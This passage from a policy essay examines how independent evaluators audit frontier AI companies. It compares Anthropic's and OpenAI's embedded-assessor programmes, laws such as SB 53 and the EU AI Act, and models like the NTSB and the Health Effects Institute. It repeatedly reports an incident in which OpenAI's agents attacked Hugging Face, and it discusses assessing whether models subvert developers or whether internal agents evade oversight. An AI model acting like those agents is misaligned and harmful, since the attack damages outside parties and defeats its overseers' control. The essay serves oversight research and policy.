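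The access may matter even more than the right to publish. Someone who sits in the office and reads internal documents can find a danger missing from Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested models too late, just before public release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a test of the finished model reveals little about how the company monitors it or responds when it misbehaves. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than the point at which outsiders usually test.

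METR has not yet shown what it can do with this freedom. It published two reviews in the five weeks after the announcement, but each covered a section of Anthropic's August risk report, so the company had again chosen the subject. By late November, METR had not listed a report on any incident at Anthropic. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it after a report it disliked.

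METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. In the middle tier, evaluators see less but can publish without permission, subject to the same redactions. In the lowest tier, they do narrow reviews with whatever access Anthropic grants and need its consent to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of the August report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may give it more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

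Anthropic says that newer partners start with less access while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. That is a reasonable basis for limiting access to dangerous information, but a weaker one for a veto on publication, since redactions could protect the same secrets. An evaluator who hopes to be given more access also has a reason to be agreeable. If SecureBio never published its review, readers couldn't tell whether SecureBio had failed to finish it or Anthropic had refused permission, unless SecureBio was free to tell them.

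### OpenAI's version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, on terms that differ considerably.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run and adjust its searches and experiments as it learns more. This improves on the seven fixed questions of the summer, and it covers training, which OpenAI had then excluded. But the scope was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for such an assessment, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"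 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI with a team of six, testing four claims, one of which is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It will publish two reports that list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

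Conversations with staff have tighter conditions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know about the refusal. OpenAI also selects the staff whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint about a manager might well decide not to come forward.

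Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside judgement of OpenAI.

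NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The programme may be a sensible pilot, but it doesn't give assessors employee-level access, because employees can talk to colleagues without asking first.

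### Standards that evaluators write

The field lacks agreed standards, as OpenAI says, but evaluators have begun to write them. In July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published the questions it thought an outside investigation of such an incident should answer. According to The Decoder, investigators looking for root causes would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably fix the cause. They would need to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

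METR can't make a company accept this list, but readers can compare a company's terms with it. Without it, few people would have noticed that the Hugging Face investigation left out training. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* extends the approach to routine assessments. It proposes studying whether training may hide evidence of worse misalignment, whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its November footnote, OpenAI in effect admitted that it had fallen short of the first proposal.

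Companies can write standards too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw that a criminal could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning. A good standard would therefore allow the delay only for exploitable security flaws and set an end date for it.

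Evaluators' standards can have an agenda bias too. METR specialises in what AI agents can do without supervision, and its proposal describes how developers could work with METR. A body that specialised in employment discrimination would ask different questions. METR's questions are good for an inquiry into rogue agents, but a company could answer all of them without telling the public anything about whether its models treat job applicants fairly.

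Anthropic's published standard for evaluators requires expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence. Independent evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture is hard to reconcile with that independence. Accenture and Faculty, an AI firm it bought this year, will look for weaknesses in Anthropic's models by attacking them, evaluate the models' alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase, and each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

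Companies pay their auditors too, but Accenture has a valuable partnership to protect, and no rules like those for auditors require it to refuse an inadequate scope. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, because it thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

METR comes closer to the standard but doesn't fully meet it. It takes no fees from the companies, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, but much of its work depends on the companies' cooperation. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think METR is not truly independent of Anthropic, because the company has links to the AI safety movement that METR came from. Shared beliefs make it more likely that METR and Anthropic would overlook the same question, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. An evaluator from a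 different background would therefore be a useful addition.

### Questions set by law

A legislature can require a company to answer a question it would rather avoid. This achieves much more than requiring an audit but letting the company choose the question.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law sets some of the topics, but the company writes the framework and the law doesn't require an outside audit. Even if it did, an auditor who checked only whether the company had kept its promises would be letting the company choose the questions, and a company that promised very little could pass easily.

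Another Californian proposal, SB 813, would have let outsiders choose more of the questions. Under the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems, and each body would have submitted its own plan for assessing risks. The bodies would have chosen most of the questions, subject to the attorney general's approval. Developers who obtained a certificate would have gained some protection in court. But developers could have picked the body that certified them, which would have given bodies that depend on applicants a reason to make their questions easier. AB 1405, a related bill in the same legislature, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. It addresses who is fit to conduct an audit but leaves the subject of the audit to other laws.

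The European Union goes further in fixing the questions. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice gives them a way to show they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. They normally have to bring in independent external evaluators, but the code allows exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

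The company still picks the evaluators and negotiates most of the details with them. But the Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access that can include the source code. This power could matter even if the AI Office rarely uses it, because an evaluator can respond to a company that refuses a reasonable request by pointing out that a regulator could legally demand the same thing.

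The White House accord of September 2026 has no such power behind it. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and by Anthropic's account they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both present their new programmes as ways of meeting the accord, although one company lets evaluators talk freely to staff and the other approves in advance which staff they can talk to. If both programmes can meet the accord, it leaves the scope of assessments largely open.

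A lawsuit can also change who asks the questions. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A state that sues can demand internal documents on matters the company would never have allowed an evaluator to investigate. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' research strategies this way. But a court case is slow, its questions have to bear on the legal claims, and the parties may settle before the public sees the answers.

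### Joint funding and the Health Effects Institute

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry needed research on the health effects of vehicle emissions, but neither trusted studies that the other had paid for. AI companies and governments face a similar problem now. The EPA and the industry set up the Health Effects Institute and agreed to share the cost of its core work about equally. The institute has its own board. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies, and a second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not the sponsors like them.

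The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. A Harvard study had found that people in the most polluted of six American cities died at a rate 26% higher than people in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it tightened its limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data, which the researchers had promised participants they would keep confidential. Harvard asked the institute to arrange a reanalysis. A separate team, which the critics had not chosen, checked the data and tried other ways of analysing it while protecting the participants' privacy. In 2000, the team largely confirmed the original results.

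Joint funding helps only if the sponsors can't each strike out the questions they dislike. Suppose there are 100 important questions about a technology. The industry would exclude 30 of them and the government 20, with five on both lists. If the industry pays alone, 30 questions go unstudied. If both pay and each has a veto, 45 go unstudied. If an independent committee can study anything that at least one sponsor will tolerate, only five go unstudied. An AI institute with two or more sponsors would therefore need a committee like the Health Effects Institute's, and the five questions that both sponsors exclude would still need a third funder.

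It would also need a right of access to unreleased models. Without one, researchers could study those models only with the company's permission, so an institute that chose all its own questions might still be unable to answer the important ones. The Health Effects Institute can mostly do without such a right because researchers can measure the air beside a road and count deaths in a city without asking a car maker.

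### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has that kind of access by law. It investigates civil aviation accidents and can subpoena records and testimony. Congress funds it, and it is independent of the Department of Transportation, which regulates airlines. It depends on the companies' knowledge, so it invites the airline, the manufacturer and others to join an investigation as parties. Their engineers help establish the facts, and the parties may suggest conclusions, but the NTSB decides the probable cause and writes the report.

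In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. A narrow inquiry could have stopped there, but the NTSB went on to examine Boeing's factory and concluded in 2025 that the company had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also blamed ineffective oversight by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. When Boeing gave journalists information from the investigation without permission in 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information investigators were producing.

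The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them, though the Department of Transportation has to respond to the recommendations it receives. American law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, partly so that the inquiry doesn't become a trial. An investigator of AI companies might need similar protection, because employees would be less candid if their answers could cost the company billions of dollars in court.

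| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | METR, within what it can see | METR, with free model access from companies | Anthropic | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact |
| External evaluators under the EU code | The code sets the main risks; the company and evaluator settle the details | Usually the company | The company, unless the AI Office intervenes | Depends on their contract |
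| Health Effects Institute | Its research committee, with advice from sponsors | Government and industry | Varies; much of the evidence is outside the sponsors' control | Neither sponsor |
| NTSB | The NTSB | Taxpayers | The NTSB, through subpoenas | Not the company |

The NTSB is the strongest model for investigating incidents, but it relies on knowing that an incident has happened, which would be harder with AI. Plane crashes are easy to see, whereas OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and other incidents may never leave a company's network. An AI investigator would therefore need companies to be required to report incidents, and perhaps evaluators already inside those companies who could notice unreported ones.

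### Secrecy, staffing and closeness

Companies can reasonably worry that each outsider with deep access is another person who might leak a secret or fall for a hacker's trick. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March this year, and that someone later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case. In February, METR (2026) described its defences, which include monitoring for compromised accounts and security tests at least once a year. The team at Anthropic also works separately, so METR researchers on other projects with the company can't see the team's material.

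These precautions reduce the risk but can't remove it. Still, secrecy is a reason to control who sees the evidence and what they publish, but it rarely justifies banning a question. The Harvard data stayed confidential while another team checked it. The NTSB isn't allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. OpenAI could likewise have let investigators examine its training records on its premises and report whether training had caused the attack, without publishing the method.

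A shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. The security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The two companies also share some evaluators, since METR works with both.

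Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but that makes it more important for them to control the questions. They can learn a good deal from a sample if they choose it themselves. Suppose a company runs 600 projects a year, 20 of them have a serious safety fault, and the team has time to examine 60. If the team picks the 60 at random and recognises any fault it sees, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the company picks them and avoids the projects it is worried about, the chance could be close to zero.

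Evaluators who work in a company's office may also come to see things as the company does. They eat lunch with people they like, learn how hard the work is and start to find the company's explanations natural. Some may hope for a job there. OpenAI's rules provide for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, and rotating staff, as bank regulators do, would also help. The Hugging Face investigators worried about future access. A legal right of access would have removed that worry, but a fund that paid evaluators regardless of their findings would not have, because OpenAI would still have decided whether to invite them back.

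Laws have a disadvantage too, because legislators can only list the dangers they know about. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk largely by its scale, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that rejects thousands of older job applicants falls outside that definition. The EU presumes a model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than a certain amount of computation to train it, but a more efficient method could produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but only after someone notices it is wrong.

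A law can avoid part of this problem by naming who chooses the questions. Congress told the NTSB to find out why accidents happen and left investigators to decide what to ask, including questions about missing bolts and factory training. A law on AI audits could list a few questions that every evaluator must answer and reserve a fixed share of the time and budget, perhaps a third, for questions the evaluator chooses without needing the company's consent.
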